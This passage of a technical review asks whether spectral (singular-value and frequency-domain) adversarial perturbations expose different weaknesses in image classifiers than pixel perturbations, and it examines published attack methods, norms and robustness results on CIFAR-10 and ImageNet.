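# Do spectral perturbations reveal different weaknesses in image classifiers than pixel perturbations?

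## Three ways to describe a change to an image

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is a grid of numbers from 0 to 1 that give the brightness of each pixel in the red, green and blue colour channels. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those numbers, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Often a person cannot see the change.

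The simplest way to describe a change to an image is to list how much brighter or darker each pixel gets. Another way treats each colour channel as a matrix and describes the change through singular values, the weights of the simple patterns that add up to the matrix. A third describes the change as a mixture of spatial frequencies, waves that range from gradual shading across the whole picture to rapid variation between adjacent pixels. A pixel attack uses pixel values both to search for a change and to limit its size. A spectral attack uses singular values or frequencies for at least one of these.

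Each of these descriptions can be converted into the others without loss, so it isn't obvious that attacks built on them should reveal different faults in a classifier. Some researchers have argued since 2018 that they do.

### The attack problem

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $f$ for the classifier. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. An attacker with full access to the model (the white-box setting) looks for the perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible within a size limit:

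$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

Here $\|\delta\|$ is a norm, which measures the size of the whole perturbation as a single number, and $\epsilon$ is the budget, the largest size the attacker may use. Most of the literature uses one of two pixel norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest single pixel change, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps on an ordinary screen, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) uses an L2 budget of 0.5 on the same images. Both budgets are conventional, but a perturbation that changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by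 the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the L2 budget.

For a neural network nobody can solve the maximisation exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of the field. One step, in its L-infinity form, is

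$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_t),y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Taking its sign keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then limits each pixel's change to at most $\epsilon$ and keeps its brightness between 0 and 1. For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shrinks the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget. Ten steps are often enough for a usable attack.

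PGD needs to come near the true maximum for the comparison to be fair, because any rival would seem to reveal new weaknesses next to a weak pixel attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients will find much better perturbations within the same budget. This is unproven, and they allowed that there might be isolated perturbations with much higher loss that such attacks would not find.

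In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. The attacker can send the model many trial images and work from its outputs, or build the perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target model.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current model and then updates the model on the perturbed images. In symbols, the attack problem sits inside the training problem:

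$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The usual yardstick is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. (Savostianova and colleagues count something slightly different, the share of images whose predicted label stays the same, right or wrong.) In 2017 the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept a robust accuracy of 46% against the strongest attack they tried. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, still rank adversarial training among the most effective defences, at roughly ten times the computing cost of ordinary training.

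If such training achieves a low inner maximum, no perturbation inside the chosen budget fools the model, but perturbations outside it still might. A gradient-based spectral attack that respects the same L2 or L-infinity budget therefore falls under the 2017 conjecture and should gain little. A spectral attack with a budget in another norm may produce perturbations outside the protected region.

### Singular values

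Take one colour channel as a matrix $X$ with one entry per pixel. The singular value decomposition writes it as a sum:

$$X=\sum_{i=1}^{P}s_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each $u_i$ is a column as tall as the image, and each $v_i^{T}$ is a row as wide as the image. Their product is a full-sized picture called a rank-one pattern, in which every row is a multiple of $v_i^{T}$. The singular value $s_i$ is the weight on the $i$-th pattern. The weights are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. The $u_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the $v_i$. $P$ is the smaller of the image's height and width, and the rank of $X$ is the number of singular values above zero.

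Stopping the sum after $k$ terms gives the truncation to rank $k$. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other matrix of rank $k$ is closer to $X$ in either the L2 or the spectral norm (defined below). The share of the image's energy that the truncation keeps is the sum of the first $k$ squared singular values divided by the sum of all of them. For photographs and drawings, a small $k$ keeps most of the energy. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) plots the 28 singular values of a handwritten "2", and the first five are much larger than the rest.

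The patterns that hold little of an image's energy can still be useful to a classifier. In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020) truncated 1,000 images to every possible rank and gave them to a standard network. The images were 224 pixels square and came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Accuracy rose steeply with rank and levelled off only at about rank 100, although the patterns between ranks 50 and 100 add nothing that a person would recognise as content.

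A low-rank perturbation is a sum of only a few rank-one patterns in each colour channel. These patterns need not resemble the leading patterns of the image, so a low-rank perturbation does not necessarily change the main shapes in the picture.

"Low-rank" also has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that adversarial perturbations are "inherently low-rank", but the proof treats each image as one long list of numbers. The gradient at any given image is a combination of at most as many directions as there are classes, which is few compared with the number of pixels. "Low-rank" here describes the space in which the attacker moves. Any one of those directions, reshaped into an image, can still be a full-rank matrix.

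### Frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform describes an image channel as a sum of waves, each covering the whole image with a fixed number of cycles across and down. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) add a single wave of fixed L2 norm, with a random sign, to many images and record the error rate. Repeating this for every wave gives a map of a model's sensitivity by frequency. They don't tune the waves against the model, so the map measures average sensitivity, and an attacker may cause far more errors at a frequency where the map shows few.

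The discrete cosine transform, which the JPEG image format uses, works with cosine waves only and gives ordinary real numbers. For a channel $X$ of $d$ by $d$ pixels,

$$V_{j,k}=N_jN_k\sum_{m=0}^{d-1}\sum_{n=0}^{d-1}X_{m,n}\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\big(m+\tfrac12\big)j\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\big(n+\tfrac12\big)k\Big]$$

with $N_0=\sqrt{1/d}$ and $N_j=\sqrt{2/d}$ for all other $j$. The coefficient $V_{j,k}$ is the amount of the wave that makes $j$ half-cycles down the picture and $k$ half-cycles across it. Low frequencies sit in the top-left corner of $V$, and a frequency band is any chosen range of coefficients. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, keep only a corner block with one eighth of the full side length. For an ImageNet picture that leaves 2,352 free numbers out of 150,528.

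The factors $N_j$ make the transform preserve the L2 norm, so it amounts to a rotation of the axes. An attack limited only by an L2 budget is therefore the same problem in pixels and in cosine coefficients. The transform does not preserve the L-infinity norm.

Maiya and colleagues turn PGD into a frequency attack by filtering the gradient before each step. They transform the gradient, set every coefficient outside the chosen band to zero, and transform it back. The perturbation stays in its band under an L2 budget, but under an L-infinity budget the sign operation spreads some of it into other frequencies, so a label such as "low-frequency attack" can be approximate. They accept this to stay compatible with a standard test suite.

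The discrete wavelet transform uses short, local oscillations, which locate details in a picture better than waves that fill the whole picture. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, a study of person detectors. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, takes each block of two by two pixels and computes half the sum of the four values and half of three differences: top against bottom, left against right, and one diagonal against the other. The sums form a smaller, coarser picture, and repeating the procedure on it gives the next lower frequency band. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) use a single level of this transform for the attack in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*. They penalise any change to the coarse part, which pushes the perturbation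 into edges and texture, where people are least likely to notice it.

### Four norms for one perturbation

A small case makes the norms concrete. Suppose an attacker changes a block of two by two pixels in one channel by the following amounts, in units of 1/255:

$$\delta=\begin{pmatrix}3&-8\\4&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The two columns are perpendicular, since 3 × (−8) + 4 × 6 = 0, so the singular values are their lengths, 10 for the right-hand column and 5 for the left. Truncating to rank one keeps the right-hand column and sets the left to zero, which retains 100/125, or 80%, of the energy.

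| Norm | Rule | $\delta$ | Rank-one part of $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest absolute entry | 8 | 8 |
| Spectral | largest singular value | 10 | 10 |
| L2 | root of the summed squares, of entries or of singular values | 11.18 | 10 |
| Nuclear | sum of the singular values | 15 | 10 |

The L2 norm can be computed from either a matrix's entries or its singular values, because the squares of each add up to the same total, here 125. Matrix textbooks call it the Frobenius norm. In Kumar, the "2-norm" of a matrix means the spectral norm, not the L2 norm. No singular value of an image can change by more than the spectral norm of the perturbation, which is 10 in this example.

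The same block can also be described by its frequencies. At this size the cosine and Haar transforms are identical, and the four coefficients are 2.5 for overall brightness, −7.5 for the contrast between top and bottom, 4.5 for the contrast between left and right, and 6.5 for the contrast between the two diagonals. Their squares also add up to 125, but none of the coefficients equals a singular value.

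Much of the singular-value literature relies on the nuclear norm. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) uses it directly to limit the size of an attack, because mathematicians have long used it to find low-rank solutions. Savostianova and colleagues compute it for each of the three colour channels and average the results. For a matrix of rank $r$, the nuclear norm lies between the L2 norm and $\sqrt r$ times the L2 norm, so it is larger for a perturbation that spreads over many patterns than for a concentrated one of equal L2 size.

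"Equal budgets" therefore has no meaning unless the norm is specified. Scaling the rank-one part in the table up to the L2 norm of $\delta$ increases its entries by 12%. Scaling it up to the nuclear norm of $\delta$ increases them by half, which makes its L2 norm 15, compared with 11.18 for $\delta$, and its largest pixel change 12, compared with 8. Perturbations with equal norms can also look different. Jere and colleagues show a picture with faint noise all over and the same picture with a conspicuous patch, both at the same L2 distance from the original.

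### What would count as failing differently

The singular-value version of the idea comes from a remark by Savostianova and colleagues, whose attack is a form of PGD restricted to low-rank perturbations. They write that a perturbation with a small nuclear norm can be interpreted as "targeting the frequencies (the singular values) rather than pixel values". This interpretation needs testing. It also equates frequencies with singular values, although a fine checkerboard has rank one and a high spatial frequency.

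There are three views on whether spectral attacks reveal different weaknesses. Savostianova and colleagues, who study singular values, and Guo and colleagues, who study frequencies, argue that spectral attacks act on the structure of an image and so expose weaknesses that pixel attacks miss. Sceptics reply that spectral attacks find the same weakness as pixel attacks, either expressed in other coordinates or reached with a larger perturbation budget. A third view is that the answer depends on the data and the training. Maiya and colleagues call the vulnerable frequencies "simply dataset dependent", and *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) links them to both the dataset and the model's own frequency bias.

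A higher success rate doesn't show which of these positions is right. Suppose a spectral attack searches only among low-rank perturbations within some L2 budget. A pixel attack with the same budget could also return any of those perturbations, so a perfect pixel search would succeed at least as often. If the spectral attack still succeeds more often, its search was more efficient. If it succeeds more often under a different norm, its budget may have allowed a larger set of perturbations. Four tests, each run at a matched budget in a stated norm, come closer to what "a different weakness" ought to mean.

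1. *The two attacks make the classifier fail on different images.* Suppose each attack fools 40 images out of 100. If the same 40 fall both times, the attacks have found one set of fragile images. Some mismatch will turn up regardless, because PGD starts from random points, so the fair comparison is with two runs of the same attack. Robust accuracy on its own cannot answer this, since two attacks can share a score of 60% and disagree on most of the failures.

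2. *Models rank differently.* If model A resists pixel attacks better than model B but resists spectral attacks worse, then a developer who tests only with pixels would choose the wrong model. When every model loses accuracy and the order stays the same, the spectral attack is merely harsher. Small reversals between models with nearly equal scores carry little weight.

3. *Training against one attack does not protect against the other.* This is the test with the most practical weight, and it needs both directions: pixel-trained models under spectral attack, and spectrally trained models under pixel attack. Maiya and colleagues used a design of this kind within the frequency domain. For each dataset they trained 64 models, each against perturbations at a single frequency, and then attacked every model at all 64. A failure to carry over counts only if the second attack stays within a budget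 comparable to the one used in training.

4. *The errors rest on different features of the image.* Features here are the parts of a picture that move the classifier's answer, such as outlines, textures or faint patterns that no person would notice. Jere and colleagues give a reason to think that the distinction is real. On images truncated to low rank, adversarially trained networks beat ordinarily trained ones by more than 20 percentage points, though they do worse on the full images, and they show no comparable reliance on the patterns between rank 50 and rank 100. But those were truncated images with no attacker involved. To pass this test, a study would have to show that a pixel attack and a spectral attack on the same model change its answer by way of different features.

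## The view that attacks on a few singular values expose a separate weakness

In each colour channel, the gradient of the loss is a matrix with the same shape as the image. PGD treats this matrix as a list of pixel sensitivities, so their arrangement doesn't affect the attack. Researchers who favour singular-value attacks think the arrangement matters. If a few rank-one patterns carry most of the gradient, an attacker can confine the perturbation to those patterns, and a model trained only against scattered pixel noise may have little protection against it.

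### One step when the gradient is a matrix

Call the gradient in one channel $G$, with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ and rank-one patterns $u_iv_i^T$. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\langle G,\delta\rangle$: multiply each entry of $G$ by the matching entry of $\delta$ and add up the products. A standard result, von Neumann's trace inequality, caps this sum:

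$$\langle G,\delta\rangle\le\sum_i\sigma_i d_i$$

Here the $d_i$ are the singular values of $\delta$, largest first. The attacker reaches the cap by giving $\delta$ the same patterns as $G$, in the same order. The attacker then only has to choose the weights $d_i$, and the best choice depends on which measure of size the budget uses.

Under an L2 limit, the squared weights can sum to at most $\epsilon^2$. The best weights are proportional to the $\sigma_i$, so the best step is $G$ rescaled to length $\epsilon$, which is the ordinary L2 PGD step. It gains $\epsilon\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}$. If the attacker must also keep the step's rank at or below $r$, at most $r$ weights can be nonzero. The best step is then $G$ truncated to its first $r$ terms and rescaled to length $\epsilon$, which gains $\epsilon\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2}$.

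Under a nuclear-norm limit, the weights may add up to at most $\epsilon$. The first pattern gives the largest gain per unit of weight, so the best step puts all the weight there. That step is $\epsilon\,u_1v_1^T$, and its gain is $\epsilon\sigma_1$. A spectral-norm limit instead allows each pattern a weight of up to $\epsilon$, so the best step gives every pattern the full $\epsilon$.

Suppose $G$ has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is 1. The full L2 step gains $\sqrt{22}$, or about 4.69. A rank-one step of the same L2 norm gains 4, which is 85% of the full gain, and a rank-two step gains $\sqrt{20}$, which is 95%. The best step with a nuclear norm of 1 is the same rank-one step, so it also gains 4, while the full gradient scaled to that nuclear norm gains only 2.75.

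Truncation loses less of the gain when the singular values fall quickly. If all four were equal, one pattern would keep only half the gain. A CIFAR-10 channel has 32 singular values, and three patterns would keep 31% if all 32 were equal. Truncation under an L2 limit never increases the gain of a single step, so any evidence for a separate weakness has to come from multi-step attacks on real networks, where the loss is curved and the choice of budget matters.

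### An attack limited by the nuclear norm

Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, built a complete attack on the nuclear-norm step. They extended the experiments in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* and again in *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (2022). The attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, a way of optimising within a limit that dates from 1956. At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current perturbed image, finds its leading pattern $u_1v_1^T$, and moves part of the way towards the largest allowed multiple of that pattern:

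$$\delta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma_t)\,\delta_t+\gamma_t\,\epsilon\,u_1v_1^T$$

The fraction $\gamma_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so the new perturbation is a weighted average of two perturbations within the budget and stays within it without a projection. This saves computing time, because PGD under a nuclear-norm limit would need a full singular value decomposition at every step, while Frank–Wolfe needs only the leading pair of singular vectors. The attacker clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 once, at the end.

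The method tends toward low rank but does not guarantee it. Each step adds at most one new pattern per channel, and the usual run on CIFAR-10 has 20 steps, so the rank could in principle reach 20 out of 32.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a nuclear-norm attack with a budget of 1 cut accuracy from 93.94% to 2.77%, and a budget of 3 cut it to zero. PGD with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 also cut it to zero, so undefended models are of little use for comparing the attacks. Adversarially trained models allow a better comparison. On one that Kazemi and colleagues trained with L-infinity PGD, accuracy fell from 81.25% on clean images to 49.95% under PGD, 44.28% under the nuclear-norm attack with a budget of 1, and 3.06% with a budget of 3. The nuclear-norm perturbations at a budget of 3 had twice the L2 norm of PGD's (3.37 against 1.68), but those at a budget of 1 had an average L2 norm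 of 1.38, so they did more damage than PGD despite being smaller by that measure.

The ImageNet results are the best evidence for the view. Kazemi and colleagues attacked 4,000 photographs on an adversarially trained network whose accuracy on the clean versions was 50.02%. PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 34.52%, with an average perturbation L2 norm of 5.90. The nuclear-norm attack with a budget of 5 reduced it to 6.62%, with an average L2 norm of 5.80. In a separate run on 1,000 photographs, they compared the nuclear-norm attack with Auto-attack, a set of four strong attacks that need no tuning. Accuracy fell to 25.19% under Auto-attack at 8/255 and to 24.90% under the nuclear-norm attack with a budget of 3, which had less than a third of the L2 norm. The nuclear-norm images were also more similar to the originals, with a structural similarity score of 0.99 against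 0.89, where 1 means identical. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to its tendency to produce low-rank perturbations, which they say makes it "orthogonal to the existing adversarial attacks".

I would be slower to draw that conclusion, someone might say, because of who the opponent was.

The objection is a strong one, because the pixel attacks in these comparisons worked under an L-infinity limit, which forces them to spread the perturbation almost evenly over the picture, and the models had been trained against that kind of change. The nuclear-norm attack can change a few pixels a lot. On CIFAR-10, its largest single-pixel change averaged 0.24, or about 61 brightness steps, compared with eight under the usual L-infinity limit. A pixel attack with an L2 limit can also concentrate its changes in a few pixels, so it makes a fairer comparison.

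Kazemi and colleagues also ran that comparison on networks trained with L2 PGD, and most of the gap disappeared. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 33.31% under the nuclear-norm attack with a budget of 1, 41.01% under L2 PGD with a budget of 1, and 33.37% under the L2 version of Auto-attack. But the two budgets of 1 are in different norms, and on 1,000 images attacked with the same nuclear-norm budget, the perturbations had an average L2 norm of 1.64. (The L2 norm of a single matrix cannot exceed its nuclear norm, so the reported nuclear norm is presumably an average over the colour channels.) Auto-attack therefore lowered accuracy about as much as the nuclear-norm attack did, using perturbations with a smaller L2 norm. The matching ImageNet figures are hard to interpret, because accuracy under the nuclear-norm attack rises from 54.24% to 57.9% when the budget grows from 1 to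 1.5.

The second argument for a separate weakness is that these perturbations fall in different places from pixel perturbations. A rank-one pattern is strongest where large entries of its column and its row cross, so it can concentrate on one region of a picture. Kazemi and colleagues compare their ImageNet perturbations with class activation maps, which highlight the regions that contribute most to a network's answer. In their examples, the perturbation varies smoothly and is concentrated on the head and body of the main object, while PGD also alters the background. By their count, PGD changes about 11 times as many pixel values as the nuclear-norm attack with a budget of 1.

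The CIFAR-10 data don't support the same claim. The attack changed an average of 1,022.5 of each image's 1,024 pixels. In the 2020 paper by Kazemi and colleagues, it also changed nearly every pixel of handwritten digits. The 2022 paper also scores how much of each perturbation falls on pixels that matter to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the nuclear-norm attack and Auto-attack at comparable strength both scored 0.998. To make the perturbation local, Kazemi and colleagues had to divide the image into groups of pixels and restrict each step to one group. With a budget of 3, this variant reduced accuracy to 34.6% while changing about 225 pixels.

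The attack's perturbations rarely fooled models other than the one the attacker used. Kazemi and colleagues measured fooling rates of 12% to 18% when they transferred perturbations between three ImageNet networks, compared with 99% or more on the network under attack. If the attack exploited something common to all image classifiers, its perturbations should transfer more often. Kazemi and colleagues concluded that the perturbations depend mainly on the network, but they give no PGD transfer rate for comparison.

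### Low-rank PGD

Savostianova and colleagues fix the rank in advance. Their attack, LoRa-PGD, writes the perturbation in each colour channel as a product $UV$, where $U$ is a tall matrix with $r$ columns and $V$ is a wide matrix with $r$ rows. No such product can have a rank above $r$. The attacker climbs the loss by adjusting the two factors instead of the pixels:

$$U\leftarrow U+\frac{\nabla_U L}{\|\nabla_U L\|},\qquad V\leftarrow V+\frac{\nabla_V L}{\|\nabla_V L\|},\qquad \delta=\epsilon\,\frac{UV}{\|UV\|}$$

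Apart from scaling, the gradient for $U$ is $GV^T$ and the gradient for $V$ is $U^TG$. Each needs only one matrix multiplication beyond what PGD already computes, so the two attacks take almost the same time. The last formula sets the perturbation to exactly the chosen size, and a final clamp keeps the pixels in range.

Savostianova and colleagues try three starting points for the search. The random start fills one factor with noise and the other with zeros, so the attack begins at the unchanged image. The transfer start takes a one-step gradient attack on an undefended model and truncates it to the chosen rank. The warm-up start does the same with a one-step attack on the target model. The choice of start made no difference to PGD but changed the low-rank attack's results, usually by a percentage point or two.

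Each attack ran for 10 steps on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5, and 5,000 from ImageNet, with a budget of 0.25. The ten targets were one undefended network per dataset and eight adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. The table gives results for four of them, of which Wang2023 and Wong2020 are adversarially trained. The equal-L2 rows use the random start. A rank of 10% means about three patterns per channel on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet.

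| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, Wang2023 | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, Wong2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, full rank | 0.018 | 0.850 | 0.003 | 0.304 |
| Rank 10%, equal L2 norm | 0.080 | 0.886 | 0.017 | 0.355 |
| Rank 50%, equal L2 norm | 0.017 | 0.861 | 0.006 | 0.342 |
| Rank 10%, equal nuclear norm | 0.002 | 0.718 | 0.001 | 0.146 |
| Rank 50%, equal nuclear norm | 0.001 | 0.822 | 0.001 | 0.208 |

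These numbers include every image whose predicted label stayed the same, whether or not that label was correct. They can therefore differ greatly from ordinary robust accuracy on ImageNet, where adversarially trained networks misclassify many unperturbed photographs.

At equal L2 norm, the low-rank attack comes close to PGD but seldom beats it. On Wang2023, PGD changed the label of 15.0% of images, and the low-rank attack changed 11.4% with only three patterns per channel. On Wong2020, PGD changed 69.6% and the low-rank attack 64.5%. So changing a small part of the spectrum produces most of PGD's effect, as the gradient argument implies. On all eight adversarially trained models, however, PGD changed more labels than the low-rank attack did at any rank and from any start. The low-rank attack clearly beat PGD only on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, where the transfer start at rank 50% reduced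 accuracy to 0.009, compared with 0.018 for PGD.

Matching the nuclear norm reverses the result. Savostianova and colleagues scale each low-rank perturbation to match the nuclear norm of the PGD perturbation, and rank 10% then leaves 11 to 19 percentage points fewer labels unchanged than PGD on the adversarially trained models. The effect of rank also reverses, so that using fewer patterns makes the attack stronger. They attribute this strength to the concentration on a few sensitive patterns, but the scaling also gives the low-rank perturbation a larger L2 norm. They show sample images in which both perturbations look equally faint, but report no test with human viewers.

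A side experiment in the LoRa-PGD paper counts against a separate weakness. When ordinary PGD was run to the end and the finished perturbation was truncated to rank $r$, robust accuracy was essentially the same as with LoRa-PGD, so searching among low-rank perturbations from the beginning brought no extra success. The natural reading is that the low-rank attack recovers the main part of what the pixel attack had already found. LoRa-PGD was faster, however, taking 728 milliseconds per batch of 100 ImageNet images against 3,167 for truncation, and at 10% rank it cut the storage for 5,000 CIFAR-10 perturbations from about 12 megabytes to 2.3.

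### How low is the rank of an ordinary attack?

The idea for LoRa-PGD came from Savostianova and colleagues, who compared the singular values of 5,000 images before and after PGD and saw that many of the values hardly changed. In 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated this with more attacks and models, using 1,000 random images for each setting. They tested PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, on three types of ImageNet network, an adversarially trained network and a classifier of bird species. About 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet and about 80% on the birds. Liu and colleagues infer that the perturbations are "intrinsically low-rank".

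The inference is weaker than it looks because the histogram shows changes in the image's singular values, not the singular values of the perturbation. A mirror image has exactly the same singular values as the original, although nearly every pixel differs and the rank of the difference can reach half the maximum. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the image's $i$-th singular value by roughly $u_i^T\delta v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the image's $i$-th left and right singular vectors. Components of $\delta$ of the form $u_i v_j^T$ with $i \neq j$ barely change the singular values, so a high-rank perturbation can produce a histogram with most of its mass near zero.

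Liu and colleagues also report a more direct test. When they kept only the top 20% of the singular values of each Carlini–Wagner perturbation, the median L2 norm rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Truncation alone can only shrink a perturbation, so 2.44 is presumably the size at which the truncated version fools the model again. If so, an attacker who drops four fifths of the patterns needs a perturbation about 7% larger. By the one-step arithmetic above, the remaining patterns would then hold about 87% of the gradient's energy. This is good evidence that attacks are concentrated in a few patterns. But a separate weakness would have predicted that restricting the attack to low rank helps it, and here the restricted attack needed a larger perturbation.

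Adversarial training seems to strengthen this concentration. Savostianova and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of fixed L2 norm had a smaller nuclear norm on adversarially trained models than on undefended ones, which means they spread over fewer patterns.

*SRAP* (2026) includes a control that the classifier studies lack, although it addresses a different task, protecting photographs of faces against face-swapping software. It truncates PGD perturbations channel by channel. The control shuffles a perturbation's pixels, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement, to show what the singular values would be without any structure. The paper also compares attacks from independent starting points and finds that their leading patterns span similar spaces, with the best agreement relative to a baseline at around 45 patterns. This suggests that the leading part of a perturbation depends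 on the model and the picture rather than on the random start. Whether the same holds for classifiers is open, and 45 patterns is many more than the three that LoRa-PGD uses on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks with a limited number of queries

The largest gains in this literature come from the black-box setting, where the attacker has to estimate the gradient. Trying random directions in a space of 150,000 numbers is slow, so a good guess about which directions to try helps a lot. Liu and colleagues base their guess on a different network's gradients. They compute these gradients on 9,000 images, emphasise the regions that explanation methods mark as important, and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the results. The attacker then draws random points in the compressed space and decodes them into trial perturbations.

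Adding this step to HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced the median L2 norm of a successful perturbation on the bird classifier from 2.64 to 0.82. Plain HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to bring accuracy down to 66%, and the new version needed fewer than 1,000. The median fell less on an ImageNet vision transformer (from 1.63 to 1.07) and on a classifier of car models (from 2.94 to 2.51). On a bird classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, it fell from 2.95 to 0.88, so the defence gave little protection against the modified attack.

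The learned space transferred between types of image. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, plain HopSkipJump needed perturbations with a median L2 norm of 1.81. Using an autoencoder trained on gradients from face photographs reduced this to about 0.76, and using one trained on ImageNet gradients reduced it to about 0.6. Different networks seem to share some of the directions in which they are easy to fool. This result is more favorable to the view than the poor transfer of the Frank–Wolfe perturbations.

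Whether low rank explains the success is less clear, because a perturbation drawn from a low-dimensional space can still be a full-rank matrix. When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, the standard way to find a linear low-dimensional space in data, the attack did about as well as plain HopSkipJump. The comparison is imperfect because they kept 9,024 components from the gradients of 9,000 images, so the space was not small. Still, the benefit came from a non-linear model of the gradients, and the experiment gives no evidence that a few singular values were responsible.

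## The view that frequency-domain attacks find what pixel attacks miss

Frequency attacks also have their largest advantage when the attacker cannot see inside the model. Their supporters attribute this to what networks learn from photographs. Low frequencies carry most of a photograph's recognisable content, which is why JPEG can discard many of the high ones, and Guo and colleagues reason that a trained network probably responds most to low frequencies too. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to transfer. If different architectures are sensitive to the same frequencies, a perturbation built from those frequencies should also fool models the attacker has never seen, whereas a pixel attack tends to fit features specific to one model. They write that frequency attacks "expose deeper vulnerabilities" than spatial ones.

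### Searching among slow waves

To test the idea without a real attack, Guo and colleagues first added random noise of a fixed L2 norm to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how often a standard network changed its answer. The answer changed most often when the noise contained only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, and least often when it was spread over all frequencies, as ordinary pixel noise is. An attacker who has to guess therefore does better with low-frequency noise.

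They then built this into the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label. The attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies, adds random noise, keeps the result if the label is still wrong, and moves a little closer to the original. Drawing the noise from low frequencies cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128, for perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 12.27. Part of that reduction came from fixing the size of the noise step, which meant the modified attack needed one query per step instead of two. Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of frequency better in a second experiment with the NES attack, which estimates the gradient from random trial perturbations. They changed only where those perturbations came from, and the median fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444 for targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label.

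Restricting an attack to low frequencies makes it less effective when the attacker has full access to the model. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the network on every image, both in pixels and in the lowest eighth of the frequencies, but the low-frequency perturbations had 2.5 times the mean squared error, so their L2 norm was about 58% larger. With only the lowest thirty-second of the frequencies, the attack succeeded on 56% of images. Low frequencies are useful to an attacker who has to guess, but one who has the gradient can find smaller perturbations outside that range.

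The best evidence in this work that pixel attacks miss something comes from models with a filter in front. Guo and colleagues compressed each image as a JPEG, or reduced it to three bits per colour, before the network received it. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either filter in 30,000 queries. The low-frequency version reduced the average squared error to about 0.001, the threshold they had set for success on the undefended model. The filters probably erase the ordinary attack's fine trial noise before it reaches the network, so the low-frequency attack's success reveals a weakness in the filters at least as much as in the classifier.

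### Defended ImageNet models

Searching over fewer variables is easier, whatever the variables represent. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, therefore tested whether low frequencies matter or whether any smaller search space would do. They compared four masks that kept the same number of cosine coefficients, chosen from the lowest, middle or highest frequencies or at random. On 299×299-pixel images, a typical mask kept 18.3% of the coefficients. They applied the masks in the momentum iterative method, an attack related to PGD that accumulates past gradients and had won the attack contest at NeurIPS 2017. The test set had 1,000 images, and the L-infinity budget was 16/255, or 32/255 for targeted attacks.

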